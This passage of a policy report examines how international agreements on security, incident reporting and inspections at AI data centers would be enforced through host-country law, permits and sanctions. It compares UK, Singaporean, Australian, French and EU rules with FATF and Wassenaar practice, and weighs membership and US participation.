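The forums described so far produce texts, but they cannot close a data center, fine its operator or inspect its servers. An agreed text takes effect at a data center only through the state that hosts it. The host government turns the text into a national rule, and officials write that rule into a permit or contract. Somebody then monitors the site, and somebody imposes a sanction if the company breaks the condition. If any of these steps is missing, the later ones cannot work.

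Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact's four proposed guardrails include quick reporting of incidents by developers and checks by independent experts. Even if the G20 adopted them word for word, nothing would change at data centers in its member countries until their governments acted.

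### A missed report at a 500-megawatt campus

Suppose an American developer leases a 500-megawatt campus in an allied country. A local company owns the buildings and provides the power, cooling and guards, while the developer installs its own chips and runs the servers. The host government has joined a non-binding recommendation that contains the test package. One Monday morning the developer's security staff find that someone has copied the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody is hurt and no service stops. The developer tells its lawyers and the US government, but not the host. The 72 hours run out on Thursday morning, and the host first hears of the theft three weeks later from a friendly intelligence service.

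The developer has not broken the agreed recommendation, because it is addressed to governments. Only the other members could act, and only against the host state. They would have grounds to complain if the host had never passed a reporting law, but hardly any if it had passed one and a company ignored it.

If the host country's law puts the reporting duty only on the company that runs the data center, that company can truthfully say it knew nothing about a theft of model weights, because the servers belong to its tenant. The law also has to count a theft as an incident even if it harms nobody, and to specify when the 72-hour reporting period begins. A developer may investigate an alarm for weeks before it accepts that the weights were stolen. If the period starts only when the developer confirms the theft, a report filed weeks after the alarm might still be on time.

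**Permit or contract.** Officials can close some of these gaps without going back to parliament. A planning permission or grid agreement could oblige the building's owner to put a clause in every lease requiring the tenant to warn both the owner and the government. But the government is not a party to the lease, so unless it has its own agreement with the tenant, it must rely on the owner to enforce the clause against the company that pays all the rent. The officials who negotiate these terms often want the project built, so they may drop the clause without outsiders ever finding out.

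**Monitoring.** A developer's failure to report leaves little evidence. An inspector who reads the access logs under condition (d) might notice the copying if the developer kept the logs and the inspector knows what to look for. Otherwise the host depends on a tip from an employee, another government or a journalist. In this example the US government already knows about the copying, but it might ask the developer to keep quiet during an investigation. The developer would then have to choose between following that request and reporting to the host.

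**Sanction.** Once the host knows, it can warn the developer, fine it, suspend a permit or cut the power. A small fine would achieve little, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of a three-month delay at $178 million for an American site a fifth of this size. Cutting the power would hurt the developer more, but it would also hurt the building's owner and anyone whose services run there. If the developer is building the campus in phases, the host's best sanction is probably between these two: withholding power for the next phase until the developer has reported in full and changed its procedures. This works only while the developer still wants to expand.

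### Rules that hosts already have

Several allied states are writing rules for data centers, mostly for reasons unrelated to frontier AI. They want hospitals and banks to keep running when a site fails, or they want local people to accept new construction.

| Rule | Status in late November 2026 | Who has to comply | Incident reports | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament | Data center operators, from 1 megawatt | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 | Fines, including daily ones |
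| UK Data Centre Covenant | Published 28 October | Developers who want priority for power | Information-sharing with government | Loss of priority |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Passed 7 October | Data center operators, from 10 megawatts, and large cloud providers | Required, mostly through an amended cybersecurity law | Up to S$1 million or 10% of local turnover |
| Australia's expectations of developers | Published 23 March | Developers who want priority | Left to later processes | Lower priority |
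| France's resilience bill | Passed its first reading in the National Assembly on 17 November | More than 18,000 companies in 18 sectors | Alert in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report in a month | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |

The British bill comes closest to the test package. Data centers in Britain have been critical national infrastructure since September 2024, as Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) note in *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament. They still face no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience, according to the UK government's *Data centres*. Under the bill, Ofcom, the communications regulator, could demand information, interview staff, and enter and inspect sites. These powers would meet a good part of condition (d), although no AI forum asked for the law. But Ofcom would check security and continuity of service, and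 the published plans do not mention records of who used the chips.

The leased campus would be well above the bill's size threshold. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* gives the deadlines as 24 hours after becoming aware of an incident for an initial notice and 72 hours for a full report. The duty to report falls on the provider of the data center service, which the government defines as the physical structure with its power, cooling and security systems. In the example, the provider is the local owner, who does not know about the theft. The bill's definition of an incident centres on the systems that keep the data center service running, and copying files from a tenant's servers does not affect those systems. The theft would therefore have to qualify under a catch-all category for other incidents with a significant impact in the UK. Ministers will define "significant" in secondary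 legislation and could settle the question by naming model weights there.

In October the government tried to cover AI more directly by tabling an amendment on AI incidents. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that the minister could not give MPs an example of what it would cover. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks the clause is too narrow. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. As Miller describes it, the clause would not cover the theft in the example, because people took the weights and no agent escaped control.

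Another October change matters more for common conditions. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government wants to restrict international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. Britain could then tell Norway or Australia about the theft, but apparently not Japan, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. The restriction would immediately limit a shared reporting system built through the G7 or the OECD, because Japan belongs to both.

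Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, calls the bill the most significant reform of British cyber security law in nearly a decade, but it is also taking a long time to come into force. It has taken more than five years to develop, and a House of Lords committee warned in November that it falls short of the necessary standards and that regulators need enough resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The duties will start only after the bill becomes law and ministers make secondary legislation and new codes of practice (Gowling WLG, *Regulating data centres*). Until then, the owner of the campus has no duty under the bill to report anything.

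Existing British rules cap fines at £17 million. As introduced, the bill would raise the cap to 4 percent of worldwide turnover where that is higher. But the building's owner would pay the fine, and its turnover is probably far smaller than the developer's. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for an AI "kill switch" in September. Ministers rejected an amendment to that effect, partly because blocking models in Britain would not stop others from building or misusing them elsewhere (summarized in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*). Their reasoning is weaker for a country that hosts the training run, since it could stop that run, though it could not recover weights that someone had already copied.

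### Power as the price of good behaviour

In Britain, by contrast, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests that all data centers are encouraged to meet. "Strategic" data centers must meet them to get extra government help, above all a faster grid connection. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the security test includes sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre and meeting cyber standards above the baseline. A government that wanted condition (a) or (c) could add it to this test without passing a law.

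The weakness is that a developer makes its promises to get power, and once the campus is connected, the government has already given away most of what it had to offer. Ministers would also hesitate to penalize the developer of a site they badly want. They estimate that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by 2030, and this campus would supply a twelfth of it.

Planning law could make the tests last longer. The government has drafted a national policy statement that would turn several of them into criteria for approving larger projects in England. Legal 500's examples of these criteria concern energy, not security. The draft also contains a presumption in favour of consent, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) calls powerful support for developers. Consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027, so there is still time to propose a security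 criterion.

A deposit like the one proposed by Ofgem, the energy regulator, could be a better sanction. To discourage speculative projects, Ofgem wants large data centers to post a refundable deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 for each megawatt they request, or about £119 million to £356 million for 500 megawatts. The developer would forfeit the money if it abandoned the project or broke the rules of the connection queue. Otherwise, it would get the money back when the power came on, before the site held any model weights that could be stolen. A host could instead keep a fraction of the deposit for as long as the campus runs and deduct from it for each missed report, so that it would not have to collect a fine from a foreign company.

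Singapore has avoided the timing problem by using a licence, which applies for as long as the site operates. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* gives the thresholds and penalties. The regulator can also hold operators to what they offered to win the capacity. Those that miss their economic promises may face action, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. A promise to report thefts could be enforced the same way. Here too the duty rests with the operator. A foreign developer that trained models in Singapore and sold them elsewhere would not meet the separate test for cloud providers, which counts revenue from users in Singapore. Some MPs asked whether the law would push investors toward regional rivals, but it passed with support from every party in the debate.

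Australia has chosen the lightest approach. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) describes its requirements as the foundation of a developer's "social licence" to operate. The first expectation is that developers put the national interest first, including national security and data sovereignty. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI infrastructure expectations* notes that the government has left implementation to later processes. According to w.media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres* (2026), federal authorities use the expectations, which are not formal regulation, to decide which projects to deal with first. If the developer in the example had built in Australia, the expectations alone would let the government do little more than give the developer's next project a lower priority.

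Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act sets binding deadlines of 12 hours for reporting the most serious cyber incidents and 72 hours for others. But whether the act covers a data center depends largely on whose data the center holds, such as a government's or a bank's. A campus that only trains models for a foreign company could fall outside the act.

Even a binding text can take years to become national law, as France shows. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, into national law. The French National Assembly passed the necessary bill at first reading on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64, and a joint committee of both chambers still has to settle the text, ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports. By then the European Commission had asked the EU's Court of Justice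 to impose a lump-sum fine and daily penalties on France, according to ChannelNews' *La transposition de NIS 2 de retour en débat à l'Assemblée nationale* (2026). A government that was two years late in carrying out a G7 declaration would face no comparable legal action.

The French and British bills both set deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, although no AI forum required them. European hosts may therefore have little to negotiate on the timing in condition (c), but they would still have to agree on what counts as an incident and who reports it.

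### What the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. A developer that trains a model in Abu Dhabi and sells it in Germany has to comply. One that trains a model in Finland for use only in the United States generally does not. The owner of the Finnish data center has no duties under these rules, whether or not the developer does.

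The Act still affects data centers indirectly. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, and must report serious incidents without undue delay. A provider that rents its servers can protect them only by requiring security from the host. Another article comes close to condition (b). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which could be before training starts, since developers plan large runs in advance. But the provider does not have to notify the host.

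If a provider breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Even a small part of that would worry a developer more than any fine Ofcom could impose on the data center operator it rents from. The Commission can also demand documents, test the model and order the provider to withdraw it from the EU market. These powers over models do not include a right to enter the campus.

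In the example, whether the developer must report the theft may depend on whether it planned to sell the stolen model in Europe. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, so a developer that planned to sell the model in Europe would risk breaking the Act if it didn't report the theft. If it never planned to, the Act probably does not apply. Even if the developer reported the theft as required, the report would go to the Commission's AI Office and, only where appropriate, to national authorities. An EU host that wanted to be sure of hearing about the theft would therefore need its own rule.

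### How the Financial Action Task Force gets compliance

The chain can also break between governments, when a host that promised to enforce a condition does not. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has dealt with this problem for decades. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members and no treaty, and it cannot fine anyone. Its method has four steps:

1. **Standards.** The FATF's 40 Recommendations describe the laws a country should have, such as a duty on banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional bodies and without having helped to write them.
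2. **Mutual evaluation.** Experts from other countries study the law and then visit for about two weeks. They grade whether the law matches each Recommendation and, separately, whether the system works in practice. The members discuss the report and the FATF publishes it.
3. **Public listing.** A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with a plan of what it must do to get off. A shorter "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea, comes with a call for countermeasures or extra checks.
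4. **Market reaction.** Banks elsewhere read the lists. They ask more questions of customers in a listed country, take longer over payments or drop the business altogether, because their own regulators may fine them for handling dirty money.

The last step makes listing expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 percent of GDP on average when a country joins the grey list. In a 2016 study of payment messages between banks, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that payments into listed countries fell by up to 10 percent, while payments out did not change. The first figure is large, and the true effect may be smaller because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. But governments behave as if listing hurts them. Julia Morse, a political scientist,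 found in 2019 that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing faster than others.

The FATF has grey-listed two possible hosts of AI data centers. It listed Iceland in October 2019 and removed it a year later. It listed the United Arab Emirates in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the UAE had spent almost two years tightening supervision and increasing penalties. The UAE is rich and competes hard for foreign business, and it accepted outside examination of its enforcement because it would have lost some of that business by staying on the list.

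The system is better at producing laws than results. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its Recommendations, up from 36 percent a decade earlier. Yet 97 percent of the 120 countries assessed got low or moderate grades for how well banks and other private firms prevented money laundering. Ronald Pol, a critic of the approach, estimated in 2020 that it affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Powerful members are also less likely to be penalized. Evaluators criticized the United States in 2016 for letting people hide behind anonymous companies. Congress passed a law against this in 2021, but the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025. The FATF has never grey-listed the United States.

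### Wassenaar, where each state decides alone

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It began in 1996 and has 42 participating states, including the United States, most of the EU, Japan, India and Russia. They agree by consensus on lists of goods to control. Each state writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license a given sale. The Arrangement has no evaluators and publishes no list of states that fail to comply.

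Under its rule on undercutting, a state that approves a sale of the more sensitive dual-use goods must tell the other participants within 60 days if one of them refused that sale in the past three years. They can complain, but they cannot overturn the approval.

Most participants copy the lists into national law with few changes, which saves exporters from dealing with dozens of different lists. But when a government objects to an item, the others can only wait. In December 2013 the participants agreed to control "intrusion software", tools for secretly breaking into computers. The EU applied the control at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, and security researchers protested that it would stop them from sharing information about software flaws. The United States negotiated changes to the text in 2017, issued an interim rule in October 2021 and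 published its final rule in May 2022. That was more than eight years after the original agreement, and nobody penalized the United States for the delay.

The consensus rule has become a bigger handicap since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Russia can block additions to the lists. Several participants, including the United States, Britain and Japan, have since introduced similar controls on technologies such as quantum computers under national law, without waiting for agreement in the Arrangement.

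### Which model fits a data center

Governments would apply hosting conditions much as they handle export licences under Wassenaar. Each host would decide on its own permits, much of the information would be too sensitive to publish, and experts would have to keep updating technical limits such as the 10^26 threshold. Wassenaar's undercutting rule would transfer as easily as the notice rule for export credit. A host that accepted a project after another had refused it on security grounds would have to tell the other members.

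But a data center stays in place, so examiners can visit it years after the host approved it, whereas governments often lose track of machines once they have been exported. In this respect hosting conditions are closer to the FATF's standards than to export controls. Both hosting conditions and the FATF's standards also require governments to supervise private companies that know far more than the governments do, in an industry they are trying to attract. The FATF's practice of grading laws and results separately would be particularly useful, as it is in the OECD's bribery reviews.

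The market reaction is harder to reproduce. Banks avoid listed countries because dealing with them is risky, and listing could have a similar effect for condition (a). A developer would hesitate to put its best model in a country with a published record of poor site security, and insurers and lenders might charge more. For conditions (b) and (d), listing would have the opposite effect, because some developers would use a public list of hosts that do not ask for notice of training runs or send inspectors to decide where to build. Condition (c) falls somewhere between, because customers want to know about thefts but the companies that suffer them often prefer not to disclose them.

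Someone other than the market would therefore have to penalize noncompliance with the conditions that developers dislike. Chip suppliers could do this if their governments told them to, and governments that buy AI services could do it by refusing models trained at sites in listed countries. Neither would happen soon. The FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, eleven years after the G7 founded it.

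## Large or small membership, with or without the United States

States that want common hosting conditions have to decide how many governments to include and whether to include the United States. A larger group leaves developers fewer places to escape the rules, but it often has to settle for weaker ones. Including the United States would bring in the government with the most power over chips and operators, but also the one most likely to object to inspections.

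### Depth against breadth

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. By the mid-1990s, one school of scholars had concluded that treaties rarely need penalties. They argued that a government that falls short has usually misread an ambiguous text, lacked the means to carry it out, or run into social and economic changes beyond its control. They proposed clearer procedures, technical help and more openness as remedies.

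Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which treaties to sign, so they may comply well because they chose treaties that require little of them. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment for violations.

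Their model has two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. If one of them breaks the treaty, the other suspends it for a number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if a violation leads to two periods of suspension. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. To deter cheating, the punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it gained, however much or little harm it did to others.

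By this definition, the test package contains both shallow and deep conditions. European hosts are already preparing to require incident reports within 72 hours, so the deadline in condition (c) would change little for them. Condition (d), on inspections, would be deep for almost everyone. If a host waived an inspection to win a multibillion-dollar campus, and the other members responded by not sending it incident reports for a year, the host would still gain far more than it lost.

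The history of oil pollution at sea suggests that cheating is harder when rules require equipment that inspectors can see. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge, but discharges were roughly three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could see the tanks in port. As Downs and colleagues stress, the port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Much of condition (a) could work similarly, because an examiner can see and certify locks, alarms and separate server rooms. An unannounced training run, under condition (b), is harder to see, much like a discharge at sea.

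The older view still explains some failures. A host with only three qualified inspectors might miss half its inspection visits without intending to cheat, and training more inspectors would help it more than a penalty would.

Small groups may reach deeper agreements because they can leave out the governments that would be most tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why many deeply cooperative agreements have few members, but they say they do not know whether states must choose between an ambitious agreement and a broad one.

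Excluding unreliable governments also works less well for hosting than for trade. Members of a trade agreement can deny its benefits to outsiders, but hosts that agree on inspections cannot stop a developer from building in a country that refused to join. The governments most tempted to waive inspections are those competing hardest for sites.

### Hard and soft law

A large group can also make an agreement easier to accept by softening it. Political scientists consider an agreement softer if it does not bind its parties, is less precise, or gives an outside body less authority to interpret it and settle disputes. The Framework Convention is binding but vague, so a party can comply without requiring anything new of a data center. An OECD recommendation containing the test package would not be binding, but it would be precise enough for reviewers to tell whether a country's law matched it.

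Softer texts are quicker to agree, let governments keep more of their sovereignty, and are easier to adjust if a technology develops in an unexpected direction. Being easy to adjust matters most for condition (b), because the threshold of 10^26 operations will soon cover many more models. A theft of model weights will still matter in ten years, so states have less reason to avoid a binding duty to report one.

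### Why governments prefer one forum to another

The forums that deal with AI overlap, and none ranks above the others. Faude (2009), citing Raustiala and Victor (2004) among others, observes that international institutions interact even when each mainly addresses its own problem.

Intellectual property has even more forums, including bodies for trade, food, health and plant varieties. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) attributes forum shopping, the practice of picking the body most likely to give the desired result, partly to conflicting preferences and partly to specialization among government agencies. Responsibility for AI is similarly divided among agencies. Digital ministries work through their own G7 track, the US State Department runs Pax Silica, and safety institutes meet in the Network. One government could easily take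 a slightly different position in each.

A government may also care more about the precedent than the immediate result. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch, 2007) examines disputes that a country could take to either the World Trade Organization or a regional body, including cases about Mexican brooms and Canadian magazines. Busch argues that the complaining country considers where a ruling would help it in later cases and where other members could use the same ruling against it.

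By this logic, Washington might let Australian inspectors into an American-run data center under a private arrangement but refuse to accept the same right in an OECD text, because India or the United Arab Emirates could cite only the OECD text when seeking that right for themselves. A host such as Norway would prefer the OECD text because other hosts could cite it, and Norway wants rival hosts to carry out inspections too.

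If no existing forum suits them, governments can change one or create another. Jupille and Snidal's *The Choice of International Institutions* describes these options as requiring more resources and carrying more risk. China chose to create a forum. In July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States used the G20, to which it already belonged. On 2 September, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement backing pro-innovation policy. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the start of an American answer.

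### How much capacity a group covers

The number of members is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough, because one host may have more computing capacity than fifteen others combined. A simple measure of coverage is better:

**coverage = frontier capacity in member states ÷ frontier capacity in all allied states**

The numerator and denominator both exclude the United States. Frontier capacity here means the power supply, in megawatts, of sites that could train or run the most capable models.

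The following figures are invented. Suppose 30 allied states have 10,000 megawatts between them, of which the largest host has 3,000. The table shows three possible groups that include this host, and what happens to each group if the host leaves.

| Group | Capacity with the largest host | Coverage | Capacity without it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 5,400 MW | 54% | 2,400 MW | 24% |
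| Ten states | 7,200 MW | 72% | 4,200 MW | 42% |
| Twenty-five states | 9,500 MW | 95% | 6,500 MW | 65% |

The group of ten, which includes the largest host, covers more than the 24 states left in the biggest group when that host leaves. Negotiators in this example should therefore put more effort into persuading the largest host than into recruiting fifteen small ones. The largest host can work this out too and may demand weaker conditions in exchange for joining.

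The result also depends on who counts as an ally. If officials decide that the missing host is not an ally, its 3,000 megawatts drop out of the total and the same 24 states cover 93 percent, even though developers can still build in that country. The total should count every country where an American developer could realistically put a frontier site, including the UAE, regardless of diplomatic status.

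Planned capacity may matter more than existing capacity, since hosting conditions would mostly apply to new sites. If the largest host had half of planned capacity, the other 29 states together could cover at most 50 percent of new construction.

A single percentage also does not show how strict the agreement is. Calculating coverage separately for each condition would be more informative. If all twenty-five states accepted incident reporting, ten accepted the security standard and seven accepted inspections, coverage would be 95, 72 and 54 percent respectively. A small group of states could then go ahead with inspections without giving up broad agreement on reporting.

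Nobody yet knows the real figures with much confidence. Epoch AI tracks AI chips by owner, not by host country, and even its ownership breakdown is not definitive. It attributes a significant minority of computing power to "Other" customers. It also thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, so counting all the AI chips in a country would overstate its frontier capacity.

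### The case for including the United States

American participation would make the conditions much easier to apply abroad, though it would not change coverage, because the measure excludes American sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If the US government supported a hosting condition, it could press all five companies to meet it everywhere, including in countries that had not joined.

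Washington also controls the export of advanced chips. The Commerce Department's rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

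Suppliers have to ask foreign data centers about their customers. If a data center will not answer, the US government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Chips already installed abroad may also need new authorization if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

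Few hosts could obtain this much information alone, and the American counting method would be useful for condition (b). The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several sites. The limit is also low, since 750 H100 chips running at full speed at 16-bit precision would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. If Washington expects operators to identify customers that small, it can hardly argue that they cannot notice a frontier training run.

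The rule does less for condition (a). It formally rescinds most of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, including the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington never enforced the diffusion rule, so little changes in practice. But a security standard at hosted sites would now be one of the few legal protections for weights abroad.

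### The American objection to international rules

The Trump administration's policy is to oppose global AI governance. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists rejecting such governance among the American delegation's themes in February. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme of control" over AI. He also warned against letting dialogue "in this forum and in others" drift towards global governance, according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Those other forums could easily include the G7 and the OECD.

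The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements at home. In June Trump signed an executive order calling on companies to let the government review models before release, and his September accord with six companies is also voluntary. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, similarly told its summit on 25 June that governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). A host that asked for binding inspections would be asking Washington to accept the kind of binding rule it has avoided in domestic policy.

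The administration is more flexible about security. Helberg said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity threats and risks to physical infrastructure. It had not made a final decision, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Conditions (a) and (c) fit those subjects, but (b) and (d) look more like the restrictions he criticizes.

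Hosts could also quote Kratsios in their defence. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he told other governments that American representatives would legislate for Americans and "You should do the same for your people". Under common hosting conditions, each state would legislate for its own people without a global regulator. This is a good argument, but it may not persuade Washington. European laws also come from elected representatives, yet Helberg told an audience in Brussels in April that the EU's rules were pushing American companies away.

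Close partners may gain less from American participation than they expect. The US Commerce Department released the chip rule within a day of the San Francisco Declaration, which Singapore, the UAE and Israel had signed. The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and the UAE, with exceptions. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have another form of approval. In Singapore, the exception covers recipients headquartered in the US, which gives them an advantage over local operators. This will probably lead to more American-run sites there and more American influence over the conditions their operators accept.

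### What hosts could agree without Washington

Hosts can adopt all four conditions without the United States signing on, because each has jurisdiction over its own territory. They could agree on the same security standard and definition of an incident, add together the parts of any training run split among their countries, and promise to warn one another before waiving an inspection.

The difficulty would come when an American company received conflicting orders, for example if a host required it to show its customer records and Washington forbade it. Hosts could make this less likely by exempting work for the US military, using inspectors with security clearances, and having them read records on site without taking copies. These limits would weaken condition (d) somewhat, but inspectors could still find out who was using the chips.

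Washington might tolerate an agreement limited to security and incident reports. If the agreement included inspections, Washington could offer a single host faster chip licences in return for dropping them. Pax Silica's hub-and-spoke design would make this easy. Washington could also ask operators to turn inspectors away, much as it kept new models from Britain's AI Security Institute for a few weeks.

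Chip controls would be a harsher response. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department can add destinations to the new rule and has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or putting entities on a trade blacklist. These measures are meant to keep computing power from China, so using them to punish a host for inspecting a data center would stretch their purpose. It would also hurt the American companies building there.

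Tariffs are a more familiar means of pressure. Downs and colleagues report that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it brought under the GATT, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory.

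Canada's retreat suggests that a single host would probably give way. Because American developers need somewhere to build, a group including several large hosts could hold out longer, but only if its members agreed beforehand to refuse separate offers. The members could also make a deal easier to reach by putting (a) and (c) in a text open to the United States and (b) and (d) in a separate agreement among themselves.

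### Dividing the work among forums

No single forum has the technical staff, political authority and review procedure that the test package needs, but several forums could share the work. The Network could draft a security standard and a definition of a serious incident. The G7, or a group of the main hosts, could endorse them and promise to change national law, and the OECD could review whether members had done so. The Hiroshima code already works partly like this, because the G7 wrote it and the OECD collects company reports on it.

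This would keep political decisions away from safety institutes, and heads of government would not have to negotiate technical details such as server locks. Governments could also join at the stage that suited them. South Korea could help draft the conditions through the Network without belonging to the G7, and India could accept OECD reviews without joining the OECD.

One drawback of this sequence is that it would take about two years, based on the seven months the Network took for its first guidance, the 11 months the OECD took for its reporting system, and a wait of up to six months for a suitable G7 meeting. This estimate assumes the forums would work as fast on inspections as they did on much easier subjects.

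Gaps can open when a text passes from one forum to the next. Suppose the Network defines a serious incident to include a theft of weights that harms nobody, but G7 leaders then endorse "prompt reporting of serious incidents" without the definition. If OECD reviewers use their own 2024 definition, which requires actual harm, they could find a host fully compliant even though its law lets operators keep such thefts secret.

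Members could also exploit the overlap between forums. *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis 2009) finds that both governments and lobby groups try to choose the set of rules that favours them, and that overlapping institutions affect enforcement as well as negotiation. A government opposed to inspections could give each forum a plausible objection, telling the Network that inspections are a political question, the G7 that they need more technical work, and the OECD that it cannot review a standard nobody has agreed.

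Agreements can also undermine one another. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, write that hard and soft law can conflict as well as complement each other. For example, a Pax Silica recommendation for faster approvals could work against a host's inspection law.

Participants could limit these problems by agreeing at the start on a single text, a deadline for each stage and the body that will review the result. Later forums could accept or reject the text but not rewrite it. This would make the drafting stage much more important, and hosts that took no part in it, such as the UAE, would have to accept the conditions as written or stay out.
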